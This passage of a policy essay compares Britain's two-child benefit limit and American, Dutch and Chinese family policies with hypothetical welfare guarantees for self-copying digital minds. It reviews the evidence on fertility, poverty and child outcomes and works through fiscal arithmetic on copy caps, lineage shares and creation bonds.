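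Fast copying would not exhaust the fund if the copies didn't make copies themselves. If each of the 1,000 originals makes one copy a month and no copy makes another, there are 121,000 minds after ten years, and the fund can supply about 2.6 million units. A government could therefore keep its promise for a very long time by letting only originals copy themselves. But it would deny copies a freedom that originals have, purely because of how they came into existence.

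### What the British limit saved

Britain's welfare system is nowhere near this kind of failure. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects the economy to grow by an average of 1.5 percent a year, which would double output in about 47 years. British birth rates have been too low to replace the population for half a century. The two-child limit saved money, but large families were not about to exhaust the welfare system.

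The official forecast is that repeal will cost £2.3 billion in 2026/27, rising to £3.1 billion in 2030/31, which is less than 0.1 percent of national output. HM Treasury's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025) gives a slightly higher figure for 2030/31, £3.2 billion, whereas the official forecast covers only Great Britain. City AM's *Autumn Budget* reported a forecast that total welfare spending would rise by £73.2 billion over five years, to £406.2 billion. Repeal accounts for about 4 percent of that rise. The newspaper attributed £34 billion of the rise to the "triple lock", the rule that sets annual increases in the state pension.

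The number of families gaining from repeal is forecast to rise from 510,000 in 2026/27 to 570,000 in 2030/31, or about 2.8 percent a year, which is faster than the economy. If this continued forever, the cost would eventually exceed any fixed share of national output. But the limit applied only to children born after 5 April 2017, so each year another group of babies came under it. *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in affected households since 2018 to this. The effect should largely end in the mid-2030s, when nearly all children will have been born after the cut-off. A government watching the first few months of copying could make the opposite mistake and take the start of a rapid doubling for a small, steady increase.

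HM Treasury assumed in its costing that higher payments and publicity would lead 11 percent of newly entitled households to claim, along with 22 percent of those who were already entitled but had not claimed. The official forecasters expect about 25,000 additional families to claim by 2029/30, at a cost of £300 million. Neither costing includes any cost for additional births.

A government can find sums like these through ordinary savings and tax changes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill* (2026) says the money will come from reducing benefit fraud and error, changing a scheme that leases cars to disabled people, and reforming the taxation of online gambling. Economic changes can also affect the welfare bill more than repeal does. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) reports that forecast welfare spending for 2029/30 rose by £16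 billion between spring and autumn. Repeal and other policy changes explained about £9 billion of the rise. The remaining £7 billion, more than twice the annual cost of repeal, came from causes such as higher inflation and unemployment.

Three billion pounds a year is still a lot of money, and a government might reasonably prefer to spend it on schools or tax cuts. Defenders of the British limit can argue this, but they cannot claim that a welfare state without a limit would go bankrupt.

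### An equal income for humans and copies

Economists and politicians have often proposed a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, for a time when AI does most paid work. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this would be very hard to sustain if digital minds had an equal claim to it. Digital minds would probably need much less to live on than humans, so as their numbers grew, an equal payment would become too small for humans long before it became too small for them.

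To illustrate the difference in living costs, they suppose that the energy needed to support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. A human would then cost 120 times as much as a digital mind. Imagine a country of 1,000 humans with £2 million a month to spend on a basic income. A human needs £1,000 a month to survive, so a digital mind needs about £8.33. One digital mind arrives, the digital population doubles every month, and the budget stays the same:

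| Month | Digital minds | Equal monthly payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | £1,998 |
| 10 | 1,024 | £988 |
| 13 | 8,192 | £218 |
| 18 | 262,144 | £7.60 |

By month 10, the payment is too small for a human to live on but still more than a hundred times what a digital mind needs. It does not fall below the digital minds' minimum until month 18.

Unequal payments could make things better or worse for humans. If the government spent each pound where it would buy the most life, nearly all the money would go to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that under such a rule, keeping a digital mind running for another year would come before keeping a human alive for another day. If the government instead paid everyone the minimum they needed, the 1,000 humans would cost £1 million and the other £1 million would support 120,000 digital minds. The money would then run short just before month 17, so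 this rule would protect the humans for about seven months longer than equal payments would.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that society would have to favour humans, restrict digital reproduction, or do some of both. They also suggest a compromise in which humans keep a small share of all resources. Digital minds might make the world so wealthy that humans could flourish on 0.01 percent of the total. Copying could not dilute this share, but the thousandth copy would still have to divide the other 99.99 percent with however many copies came later.

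They also warn that claims to transfer payments could become "effectively insatiable". If people keep making digital minds and hardware as long as it is profitable, competition could push wages down to the cost of running one more mind. Many minds would then need help, and any extra money could support still more minds instead of making the existing ones better off. Malthus had the same fear about poor relief. But this happens only if someone uses the extra money to make copies. If copying required a permit, larger payments could raise the living standards of existing minds.

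A government could avoid promising more than it has by fixing the total budget rather than the payment to each recipient. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests considering a basic income indexed to total output or total capital. If the payments together make up a fixed share of output, they can't exceed it. But each payment then depends on the number of recipients. In the example with 1,000 minds and a million units, dividing the whole fund equally would give each mind 1,000 units at first, about one unit after ten months, and roughly a quarter of a unit after a year, which would be too little to live on.

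### Hardware, storage and work

These examples assume that copies can start running as fast as someone orders them. But a copy needs a processor, and if every processor is busy, the population stops growing. Some copies that would have needed support would then never start. A shortage of hardware could therefore keep the money for support from running out, without any law against copying.

This works only while hardware is scarce and its owners insist on payment, but Shiller expects computing to be plentiful enough for most purposes. According to Caviola and Saad, energy may limit the creation of digital minds only once large numbers of them exist. By then, a government could already have promised support to all of them.

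Manufacturers could also build more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom point out that they can do this rapidly as long as the hardware's output pays for making it. The 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* considers robots that can do all physical work. With such robots, a machine economy might copy all its components every few months. If hardware, and with it the population, doubled every six months, the fund in the original example would last about five years and four months. A legislature would have time to act, but it would need to do so before the money ran out.

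A per-head guarantee could weaken the limit that scarce hardware places on copying, because the government would have to obtain hardware for newcomers. A creator might need to rent a processor for only an hour to start a copy and register it, and the government would pay from then on. The government could avoid this by counting a copy as a claimant only once someone had set aside hardware for it, but that requirement would be a kind of creation bond.

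Storing a mind is much cheaper than running one. Suppose that storage costs a thousandth of a unit a month for each mind, and that the government promises everyone only storage. If the population keeps doubling, this thousandfold saving would extend the life of the fund in the original example from ten months to just over 20. Pausing copies would help more if it also stopped them from making further copies. But a right to storage is no substitute for support, because a stored mind experiences nothing.

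The most promising reply is that copies can work. A mind that pays as much tax as its support costs does not strain the guarantee, however many such minds there are. Suppose each copy produces three units a month and pays a third of that in tax. The tax covers its entitlement of one unit, so the population could double every month without exhausting the fund. If each copy produced only two units, the tax would cover two-thirds of its support, and the fund would last 11.7 months, only about seven weeks longer than if the copies did no work.

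Whether copies can keep earning enough depends partly on what production needs besides labour. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes an economy in which machines can do everything human workers can. Output is *Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *A* is technology, *K* is physical capital, *L* is human work and *M* is machine work. Output can grow very quickly because people can produce more capital and more machines, but adding machines reduces the value of each worker's labour. A copy that works for wages would be in the same position as a human worker, since every new copy would compete with it.

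Land was the limit in the Malthusian age. People multiplied until they had used up the available land, and the value of an extra worker's labour fell to subsistence level. Scarce energy or minerals could limit copies in the same way. But the economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly increase growth while reducing labour's share of income, so wages could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, the direction of technical change, and whether production becomes more or less efficient as it grows.

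If wages did fall too far, the economy might still produce enough for everyone, but with most of the income going to the owners of machines and natural resources. The government would then have to tax those owners or own some of the assets itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* mentions proposals for funds that would invest in AI companies and distribute the returns. Such a fund would grow with the industry instead of at a fixed 10 percent a year. It could still run short if the clan doubled faster than the industry's profits did, or if the new copies produced little that anyone wanted.

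### Four rules for one original and nine copies

A government can pay for the copies, refuse to pay, or make the creator pay. Suppose an original is entitled to 100 units of computing a year and makes nine copies, none of which can earn a living. The ten minds together need 1,000 units. Four rules divide the cost differently:

| Rule | Annual public cost | What each mind receives |
|---|---:|---|
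| Full per-head guarantee | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cap after the first copy | 200 | 100 for the original and one copy, nothing for the other eight; or 20 each if pooled |
| Lineage share | 100 | 10 |
| Perpetual bond at 5 percent interest | 100, for the original | 100, after the creator has deposited 2,000 for each copy |

Full support protects all ten minds but puts taxpayers at financial risk, because the next copy would cost them another 100 units a year. If the lineage keeps doubling, the fund will eventually run short, which puts the copies that depend on it at risk too. The guarantee is safest where copying is slow or most copies can support themselves.

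The cap protects taxpayers and the first copy. The other eight copies need exactly as much as the first, but they have nothing unless the support is pooled, which leaves everyone, including the original, with a fifth of the normal amount.

A cap would also fail to protect taxpayers if it counted each creator's copies separately. The original could make one copy, which could make one of its own, and so on. All nine copies would qualify for support, and the cost would be back to 1,000 units. With a limit of two copies per creator, the number of supported minds could roughly double every generation without anyone exceeding the limit. If a generation lasted a month, it could double every month. A two-child limit does not have this effect on humans, because two children only replace their two parents, whereas a copy has a single creator. To limit the cost, the government would have to count everyone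 in the lineage, so a copy could lose support because of copying by minds it had never met.

The lineage share costs half as much as the cap and avoids this loophole, because it pays one entitlement however many copies there are. It protects taxpayers and minds in other lineages, but leaves every member of a large lineage with little support. It works best if the original has other income or the copies soon find work.

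A bond protects both taxpayers and copies if it earns what the regulator expects. A deposit of 2,000 units at 5 percent interest produces 100 units a year indefinitely, with the first payment after a year. If the interest rate fell to 2.5 percent, it would produce only 50. The 5 percent also has to be the return after subtracting any rise in the cost of computing.

The bond is hardest on originals that want a copy but have little money. The nine bonds would cost 18,000 units, or 180 years of the original's entitlement. An original that could save ten units a year at the same interest rate would need about 49 years to afford the bond for one copy. A bond that ended once the copy could support itself would be cheaper, but the public would have to help if the copy later lost its job.

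A bond would also slow a clan that wanted to grow indefinitely. In the exhaustion example, each mind needed one unit a month, or 12 a year, so a perpetual bond at 5 percent would cost 240 units. Ten doublings would create 1,023,000 copies and require about 245 million units in deposits. The clan would have to earn or borrow this before making the copies, so its growth would depend on its wealth instead of the speed of its computers.

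## Do caps reduce the number of newcomers?

Unlike a creation bond, a cap charges creators nothing in advance, so it reduces the number of newcomers only if the prospect of getting no help afterwards deters creators. If it deterred most of them, few newcomers would go unsupported, and the innocence argument would apply to few actual children or copies. A cap that deterred hardly anyone would save money mainly by withholding it from newcomers who would have existed anyway.

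In 1960 Gary Becker proposed analysing children much like durable goods, with costs and benefits that parents weigh. By this reasoning, now standard in economics, withholding a payment makes another child more expensive, so some parents should decide against having another child. New Jersey was the first state to measure how many did.

### New Jersey's experiment

The federal government let New Jersey adopt its cap on condition that the state test it with a randomised experiment. From October 1992 to December 1996, officials in eight counties randomly assigned some families to the new rules and others, the control group, to the old ones. If the two groups were alike at the start, any later difference in births should be due to the rules. Researchers at Rutgers University compared the groups, using welfare records to count births and public health insurance payments to count abortions.

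Births were 8 percent lower and abortions 12 percent higher among women under the new rules than in the control group, according to *Family Cap Provisions and Changes in Births and Abortions* (Joyce, Kaestner and colleagues, 2004). There were 2.2 fewer births but 3.2 more abortions per thousand recipients, which implies that pregnancies rose by about one per thousand, even though women under the new rules made more use of contraceptive services. Births fell by 21 percent among Black recipients, with no statistically significant change among white recipients, and the response came mainly from new applicants.

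Many of the women did not know which rules applied to them. The sociologist Peter Rossi's review of the evaluation (Rossi, in *New Jersey's Family Development Program*) highlighted a 1995 survey of the participants. Only 39 percent of the control group thought they were in it, and only 7 percent expected more cash if they had another baby, although all of them were entitled to it. Among the women under the cap, 4 percent expected more. The experiment therefore compared two groups with nearly the same expectations about extra cash.

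But this confusion does not readily explain the difference in births. If women in the control group also believed that the state would pay nothing for a new baby, they had the same reason to avoid having one, and the comparison would understate the cap's effect.

Other flaws could have produced a difference even if the cap had no effect. The new rules also let capped mothers keep more of their earnings and extended health coverage for those who left aid for work, so the experiment tested a package of reforms, not just the cap. The welfare records included a birth only if the mother was on aid at the time, so a woman who became pregnant, found a job and left before the birth would have appeared not to have had a baby. The random assignment may have failed too. *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?* (Kearney 2002) reports that more than a quarter of caseworkers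 admitted using their own judgment when assigning families to groups, though Joyce and colleagues describe the proportion as small.

The Rutgers team defended its work in *The Evaluators Reply* (Camasso, Harvey and colleagues). Officials had wrongly denied increases to 21 control-group families, but 16 of these cases came from one office, so the team saw no sign of widespread error. It also distrusted the survey, which had a 41 percent response rate and in which women reported only 29 percent of their actual abortions.

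Rossi also objected that the calculations treated each three-month record as independent, although a woman who has just given birth cannot do so again in the next quarter. The team corrected for this, and the estimated fall in births among new applicants was unchanged and still statistically significant. This answers the statistical objection well, but it does not address births missing from the records.

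A second Rutgers analysis compared the state's whole welfare caseload before and after the cap, and newspapers repeated its figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Welfare Cap Cuts Births, Study Says* (1998), for example, reported 14,000 fewer births and 1,400 more abortions over four years. The estimated fall in births ranged from about 11,300 to 15,200, depending on the statistical model. Without a control group, the researchers could not rule out that births would have fallen anyway. Kearney also points out that a cap may lead women who want more children to stay off welfare, which would reduce births among recipients without changing the number of births in the state.

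The team argued that two very different methods had led to similar results. Both showed a fall in births, but the role of abortion differed. In the experiment, additional abortions outnumbered the births avoided. In the before-and-after analysis, births fell by ten for every additional abortion, so most of the fall would have come from women avoiding pregnancy.

The findings also changed between drafts. In a 1998 memo to a congressional committee, *Analysis of Evaluations of the New Jersey Family Development Program*, Falk and Devere wrote that an early report on the experiment had found no effect on abortions. They judged the drafts of both analyses inconclusive. Levin-Epstein (1999) describes a leaked draft suggesting that abortions accounted for the decline in births.

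Arkansas ran a similar experiment from 1994 to 1997 and found no significant difference in births. This was a better test in one respect, because Arkansas introduced its cap without other welfare reforms. But Kearney reports that about half the women in each group did not know how much more money they would receive if they had another child.

Many states adopted caps after early claims of success in New Jersey, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health. The 1996 welfare law then ended the requirement to evaluate such policies, so later researchers mostly had to compare states with and without caps.

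### Comparisons between states

In *Welfare Reform* (2001), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found five studies of caps and births and considered none of them conclusive. States had usually introduced caps alongside work requirements and time limits, which could also affect decisions about children, and teenage births were already falling nationally.

The auditors thought the best of the five studies had a different problem, because it measured births outside marriage as a share of all births. If a state has 30 births outside marriage and 70 within it, the share is 30 percent. If married couples then have 90 children instead of 70, the share falls to 25 percent, even though there are still 30 births outside marriage.

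Kearney avoided this problem by counting births directly, using monthly records for women aged 15 to 34 in every state from 1989 to 1998. Eighteen states abolished the cash increase at different times during that period, so she could check whether births fell in each state after its cap began, relative to states that made no change at that point. She allowed for unemployment, other welfare reforms and each state's existing trend. Her central estimate was that births rose by 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 0.8 percent fall to a 1.1 percent rise.

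Kearney's estimate for all women aged 15 to 34 could miss an effect on women receiving welfare, because most women in that age group were not on it. If women on aid had a tenth of all births, a 10 percent fall among them would reduce the total by only 1 percent, about the smallest fall she could rule out. She therefore also examined groups more likely to receive aid. Among unmarried white high-school graduates and unmarried white teenagers, she could rule out a fall of more than 4 percent. Among unmarried women who had not finished high school, births of second and later children seemed to rise about a year after a cap began. A cap is unlikely to have caused this rise, so the estimates for smaller groups may reflect something else that was changing in those states.

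Joyce and colleagues added abortion records from 24 states for 1992 to 2000. Their main comparison covered unmarried women aged 20 to 34 with no education beyond high school in 18 of these states. Under a cap, those who already had a child could lose money by having another, while childless women would still receive support for a first baby. In states with caps, the birth rate fell by about 10 percentage points more among mothers than among childless women, and mothers' abortion rate rose by about 29 points relative to that of childless women. The differences were similar in states without caps, at 12 points for births and 25 for abortions, so the results from states with caps are not clear evidence that the caps had an effect.

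The results for teenage mothers were less clear. Their birth rate fell by 57 percent in states with caps and 40 percent elsewhere. Joyce and colleagues discounted this difference because abortions fell by as much, although better contraception could reduce both births and abortions. Their regression estimates, which adjusted for other differences between states, did not show a fall in teenage births either. The records did not identify who was on welfare, and the researchers acknowledged they could have missed a small effect.

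Dyer and Fairlie used national survey data from 1989 to 1999 to study the first five states with federal permission for a cap: Arkansas, Georgia, Indiana, New Jersey and Virginia. They compared single mothers with little education in these states with similar women in states that had neither a cap nor any other early welfare reform. They also used married women in the same states as a comparison group. Neither comparison showed an effect on births, nor did a separate analysis of New Jersey.

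Both comparisons have weaknesses. The states with caps also had other reforms, which affected single mothers much more than married ones. Surveys also contain few of the relevant births. Another researcher, Mach, estimated from a related survey that losing $50 a month reduced births by 19 percent, but only 25 women in that sample had an additional baby in states with caps.

*New Jersey's Family Cap and Family Size Decisions* (Camasso, Jagannathan and colleagues, 2003) reports the criticism that earlier studies compared benefit levels across states that differ in ways researchers cannot observe. The Rutgers team could make the same criticism of Kearney, but it has less force there because Kearney compared each state with its own past. The American evidence makes a large fall in births unlikely, but it does not rule out a fall of a few percent among women on aid.

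### The effect of Britain's two-child limit

The British limit is a better test because it began on a single date, applied throughout the country and withheld about £3,000 a year per child, several times as much as most American caps. Reader, Portes and Patrick studied it in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?* (2022), using records of about three million births in England and Wales from 2015 to 2019 and a large household survey.

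Births were falling generally, so simply comparing the years before and after the limit would have exaggerated its effect. The researchers instead divided women into four groups by occupation and number of children. Only the first group in the table was likely to lose money by having another child.

| Women's occupation and existing children | Had a child in a given year, 2015–16 | Had a child in a given year, 2018–19 | Change in percentage points |
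|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-income, two or more children | 7.54% | 6.45% | −1.09 |
| Low-income, one child or none | 3.68% | 2.87% | −0.81 |
| Higher-income, two or more children | 8.23% | 8.25% | +0.02 |
| Higher-income, one child or none | 6.45% | 6.39% | −0.06 |

Among low-income women, births fell by 0.28 points more for those with larger families (1.09 minus 0.81). But this gap may have appeared even without the limit, so the researchers made the same comparison among higher-income women. There, the change in births was 0.08 points higher for larger families than for smaller ones. Subtracting this gives an estimated effect of −0.36 points (−0.28 minus 0.08). Economists call this method a triple difference because it compares periods, family sizes and income groups. It assumes that without the limit, the gap between larger and smaller families would have changed by the same amount in both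 income groups.

A fall of 0.36 points is about 5 percent of the original rate, or roughly 5,600 births a year. This estimate depends heavily on the comparison used. The table's figures for low-income mothers of two or more would, on their own, suggest that the limit reduced births by about 14 percent.

The published article of the same title, by Reader, Portes and Patrick (2025), reports "little to no decline" in these births. It combines a triple difference with a regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden change at a cut-off, here the introduction of the limit in April 2017. If many parents had responded at once, third births to low-income families should have dropped sharply around then. A regression discontinuity is good at separating a rule's effect from gradual social change, but it can miss a response that builds slowly as people hear about the rule.

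### Why parents responded so little

A summary of the 2022 version, *The fertility effects of the two-child limit*, suggests that many parents did not know about the limit. In a related interview study, about half of the affected parents had not heard of it before having the child concerned, so it could not have deterred them.

Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. According to GAO, about 12 percent of capped American families had another child after a cap had reduced their aid. Most of those parents must have known that the state would pay nothing more. The figure does not measure the effect of caps, because nobody knows how many capped families would have had another child without the cap.

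Many pregnancies are also unplanned. Joyce and colleagues cite an evaluation in Delaware in which 82 percent of the women who had a baby while on welfare said the pregnancy was unintended. Some parents still respond to a cap by ending an unplanned pregnancy. In a survey by the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which provides abortions, 57 percent of women likely to be affected by the limit said it was relevant to their decision to end a pregnancy. But the respondents were not a random sample, and the limit could have been relevant without changing their decisions.

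Reader and colleagues also note that the limit disproportionately affected Muslim and Orthodox Jewish families, and several interviewees said their beliefs ruled out deciding whether to conceive on financial grounds. Losing £3,000 a year may also make it harder for a woman to manage her health and obtain contraception, which would offset some of the fall in births.

The last suggestion is that benefit cuts and increases may have different effects. British adults have fewer children on average than they would like, so extra money may let some have another child, but people may be reluctant to have even fewer in response to a cut.

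### When money does affect births

British ministers had some reason to expect a larger response. Their impact assessment cited research by Brewer, Ratcliffe and Smith on the increase in benefits for low-income families that began in 1999. Reader and colleagues summarise the result as a rise of about 15 percent in births among the women in couples who gained most. That is roughly three times their own 2022 estimate. Births to single women did not rise, perhaps because the reform also gave them a stronger incentive to work. The estimate for couples was very uncertain because the survey included few births.

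Research in France also suggested a strong response. Laroque and Salanié used data on the French tax and benefit system to simulate a new payment of €150 a month for each child. Their model of how families make choices predicted that the payment would raise the proportion of women with two children who have another by 4.7 percentage points. They did not measure the effect of an actual reform.

The clearest case of parents responding to a charge comes from China. Under the one-child policy, a permit for a first child was free, but most couples had to pay for a second or third. *Pricing Children, Curbing Daughters* (García 2022) reconstructs the price that each woman in a national survey faced between 1979 and 2000, accounting for exemptions such as those for ethnic minorities. The average was $13,900 in 2020 dollars. Each woman's price could change from year to year, so García could check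 whether she was less likely to have a child when it was higher.

A 1 percent increase in price reduced the probability that a woman had a child in a given year by 0.052 percentage points. About 7.2 percent of the women had a child in a typical year, so this was a fall of about 0.7 percent (an elasticity of 0.7). Because births fell less than proportionally, the government needed very high prices to reduce them much. García estimates that the policy lowered the average number of children per woman from about 2.7 to 2.4, but cautions that this calculation requires strong assumptions.

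The whole reduction was in births of girls. Women whose first child was a boy hardly responded to the price, because they tended to stop at one child anyway. Women whose first child was a girl often wanted a son as well. When another birth became more expensive, they seem to have become more likely to abort, probably after learning the fetus was female. García's data on abortions are too imprecise to settle this, but the policy raised the number of boys born for every 100 girls from about 109.3 to 110.4.

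Chinese parents were much less likely to overlook the rule. A woman had to register her pregnancy before the fourth month, and if she wanted to keep a second or third child, she signed a contract stating the price. Local officials' job evaluations depended partly on how well residents knew the policy. Parents who had a child without a permit could lose their jobs.

Officials also enforced the policy in ways that García could not measure, including forced abortion and sterilisation. If they used more force where prices were higher, some of the apparent response to price may have been a response to coercion. The Chinese estimate is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a benefit cap, which carries no such threat.

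### What might carry over to copies

Nobody has observed an original deciding whether to copy itself under a cap, so predictions have to be inferred from human behavior. Two of the reasons for the weak British response would probably matter less for copying, because most copying would be deliberate and the software could display the rule and the expected cost before copying began. A creator who cared about the money would therefore be more likely to respond than a parent who heard about the limit after the birth. The size of the effect would still depend on what creators wanted.

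A company deciding whether to start a copy would compare its running costs with the revenue it would bring in. Suppose a copy costs £1,000 a year to run and brings in £600. If public support pays for its computing, the company gains £600. If a cap leaves the company to pay, it loses £400 and has no reason to start the copy. A copy that brings in £1,200 is worth starting with or without support. A cap should therefore reduce only the copying that would be unprofitable without support.

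An original might also copy itself to collect entitlements for its lineage. Raising a child usually costs more than the benefit provides, but a copy might need less than its entitlement. If every mind were entitled to 100 units of computing a month and could live on 20, each new copy could give 80 units to the original. Copies that shared the original's aims might do so willingly. A cap that denied entitlements to new copies would remove this motive, so it would probably be very effective against such copying, even if caps have had little effect on human births.

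By contrast, the clan members in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario see having more copies as an end in itself, like parents whose religion encourages large families. They might accept poverty to make more copies.

Since the clan's copies share this wish, the average response to a cap could mislead. If 999 of 1,000 originals stop copying under a new cap and one lineage doubles every month, the cap has deterred 99.9 percent of creators. But after ten months, that lineage has 1,024 members and is more than half the population. A government that measured the effect after one month would have concluded that the cap was very successful.

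A cap could also change which copies exist, as China's fines changed which children were born. Companies might keep copying a few minds with valuable skills and stop copying everyone else. If an original could get support for only one copy, it might choose a version of itself that was cheaper to run or more obedient.

A government could test these predictions by introducing a cap in some regions before others. It would record how many copies each creator started each month, what the copies earned and whether they gave computing back to their originals. Each lineage would have to be under one rule, because a copy remembers what its original knew about the rules. Splitting a lineage between rules would leave copies confused about which one applied to them, as happened with families in New Jersey.

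If copying to collect entitlements were common, new copies beyond the limit and transfers to originals should both almost disappear. If companies were responding to costs, they should start only profitable copies. A lineage that wanted copies for their own sake should keep starting them at the same rate as long as it could get hardware. If such lineages cut back as much as the others, the prediction about the clan would be wrong.

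To tell whether a cap deters copying, officials would need to count all the copies started, not only those still running. A child who receives no benefit still appears in the population figures, but a copy stops running when nobody pays for its electricity. A cap could therefore appear to reduce the number of minds even if it deterred no one.

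## Who bears the loss when support is withheld?

When a child limit fails to prevent a birth, the parents have to decide who in the family goes without, and that may be someone other than the child the state refused to pay for.

### How a household spreads the loss

Imagine a couple with two children and £24,000 a year who spend the same amount on each person, or £6,000. They have a third child. The British child element, worth £3,514 a year by the end of the two-child limit, would raise their income to £27,514, or about £5,500 each. Under the limit they still have £24,000, or £4,800 each. (The example leaves out Child Benefit, which the family receives either way.)

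The older children would have had about £500 a year less even with the child element, because the family had one more person to support. The limit costs each of them about another £700. Together, the two older children lose twice as much to the limit as the baby does.

Real families do not divide money so evenly, and the missing £3,514 can fall on different people:

| How the family absorbs the loss | Each parent | Each older child | Third child |
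|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone gives up the same amount | £703 | £703 | £703 |
| The parents protect all three children | £1,757 | £0 | £0 |
| The family spends less only on the third child | £0 | £0 | £3,514 |

Interviews suggest that many families fall between the first two rows. The innovation charity Nesta spoke to parents of young children affected by the British limit. Many had cut their own spending, skipped meals or gone into debt to protect their children, according to a summary by the IFS. They also said that their youngest children had fewer toys and books than their older children had at that age, and spent less time in formal childcare. Nesta's *Lost opportunities* concludes that scarce money and parental stress were probably harming early development. Interviews like these are good evidence of how a loss reaches a child, but not of how large the effect is.

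American judges treated sharing within households as a point in favour of family caps, but a household can share a grant only while at least one member receives one.

Dinkel (2011), in *Welfare Family Caps and the Zero-Grant Situation*, describes a disabled Californian mother, Drusilla, who received $398 a month for her son Derrick. Because she had her second son, Dajohn, while on aid, the state's cap excluded him from the grant. When Derrick left home in January 2008, the grant fell to zero, although Dajohn met all the other conditions for aid. The family still had food stamps and Drusilla's disability payments, but the food stamps often ran out before the end of the month.

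A caseworker told Drusilla that Dajohn could receive aid if someone else looked after him. She applied instead for General Assistance, the county's support of last resort. The county refused because Dajohn technically qualified for another programme, even though it was paying him nothing, and a court upheld the refusal in 2009.

### Poverty in larger British families

The two-child limit would eventually have reduced the incomes of affected families by about 13 percent and pushed half a million children into poverty, according to the IFS. The UK government similarly estimates that repeal would lift 450,000 children out of poverty, or 550,000 when combined with other measures such as wider access to free school meals.

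The 450,000 children whom repeal would lift out of poverty are fewer than a third of the 1.5 million who could gain from it. Some of the others live in families already above the poverty line, and the rest will stay below it even with more money. A count of children in poverty therefore misses much of what a cap takes away, because a family that is already poor can lose £3,514 without changing the count.

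Large families fared badly during the years of the limit. The share of British children in relative poverty, meaning in a household with less than 60 percent of the median income, rose from 27 percent in 2010–11 to 31 percent in 2023–24. The increase came entirely from families with three or more children, since poverty fell among smaller families. In 2022, almost half of children in these large families were poor, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Two-child limit has done little to reduce birth rates*.

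According to an IFS analysis, the child limit, the overall benefit cap and the abolition of an extra payment for families with children together cut the income of a typical out-of-work lone parent with three young children in social housing by £4,000 a year, or a fifth. The limit caused only part of this loss.

Families subject to both the limit and the overall cap could receive nothing for a third child, because the limit removed the child element and the cap cancelled out the additional Child Benefit. One parent quoted in CPAG's *Two-child limit and the benefit cap fail to meet their own aims* was selling possessions to get by. CPAG also describes Jessica, a single mother of four who lost £237 a month to the limit and £500 to the cap.

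The largest independent study of the two rules ran from 2020 to 2025. Researchers from the London School of Economics, Oxford and York combined statistical comparisons with repeated interviews, following some families for three years. Their summary, *The two-child limit* (2025), concludes that the limit had no substantial effect on births and did not help parents move into work. It also reports that the limit increased child poverty, with clear signs of harm to mothers' mental health and negative effects on children. The researchers found no other European country that restricted means-tested support to two children.

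A 2025 study by Cook, which the IFS cites, did find a small effect on work. Full-time employment among mothers with a third child rose by 1.4 percentage points by the time the child was four. But about 60 percent of families with a young third child were losing money at any given time, so very few could have made up the loss this way.

### Children's development at five

Poorer children do worse at school on average, but their parents also tend to have less education and worse health, so we can't infer the effect of a benefit cut from the gap alone. To isolate the effect of money, the IFS used a regression discontinuity, the method Reader and colleagues applied to births. The IFS compared third and later children born just before 6 April 2017 with those born just after.

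The researchers linked hospital and school records for more than 90,000 third and later children in England, born between September 2016 and August 2017. They checked whether each child reached a "good level of development" by the end of the first school year, when most are five. Teachers assess language, literacy, mathematics, and social and physical development, and about two-thirds of children pass. Younger children in a school year pass less often, so the researchers accounted for age and looked for a further drop among those born after the cut-off.

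They found none. Their main estimate was close to zero, and its 95 percent confidence interval excluded a fall of more than 0.9 percentage points, which is about the difference that being 11 days younger makes. Another method excluded only falls of more than 1.5 points.

The lack of an effect is surprising given how much money families lost. Those with a child born after the cut-off lost an average of £10,200 over five years. That average includes families too well off to claim anything, while those on benefits throughout typically lost over £18,300. If only the 60 percent of families who lost money were affected, a fall of 0.9 points overall would mean a fall of 1.5 points among them, which is still small. The researchers also found no effect among children in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, or among those whose families had claimed free school meals before the birth.

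This is strong evidence that the limit did little damage to children's readiness for school, but it does not show that the families coped well. The study did not measure children's health or happiness, or their parents' stress, and parents may protect a child's results by skipping meals to buy books. It also did not follow the children's older siblings, who shared the loss.

Effects may also appear later. Researchers studying Sure Start, a network of British centres for families with young children, found larger benefits in later education than at age five.

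### The Dutch cut, a generation later

Dutch children affected by an earlier cut are now adults. The Netherlands used to increase its child benefit payments when a family had a second or later child. In 1994 the government abolished these top-ups for children born on or after 1 January 1995. In "Less for more?" (2024), Gabriele Mari of Erasmus University Rotterdam used population records and surveys to compare children born just before and just after that date.

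Mari's summary for Population Europe, *Cuts to child benefits*, reports little effect on education or health across all the families that received the benefit. But children from less well-off households were less likely to complete the academic track of secondary school if they were born after the cut, and they earned less once they started work. Their parents were more likely to fall into poverty and spent less on books, clothes and daycare. Mothers did more of the childcare, reduced their paid work and earned less in the long run.

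An effect found in one group but not on average is more likely to be a coincidence than one found in everyone. But these results fit together, since less money for books and daycare could plausibly lead to less schooling and lower pay. The Dutch cut was smaller than the British one.

The two studies are compatible because they cover different ages. The IFS found no harm to poor children at five, while Mari found harm in secondary school and at work. British children born just after the cut-off will not turn 18 until 2035. Their families began receiving the full payment when the children were nearly nine, so their outcomes may never show what a whole childhood under the limit would have done.

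### American claims about deep poverty and neglect

In an average month of 2000, about 108,000 American families received an estimated 20 percent less cash because of a family cap, according to GAO. Campaigners often make the stronger claim that caps increased deep poverty among children by 13 percent. Deep poverty means a family income below half the poverty line.

PBS repeated the figure in 2016 but attributed it to "researchers" without naming a study, so readers could not tell which children it covered or how anyone had separated the effect of the caps from that of the other welfare reforms of the 1990s. The figure is a relative increase. If it is right, a deep poverty rate of 10 percent would rise to 11.3 percent, not 23 percent.

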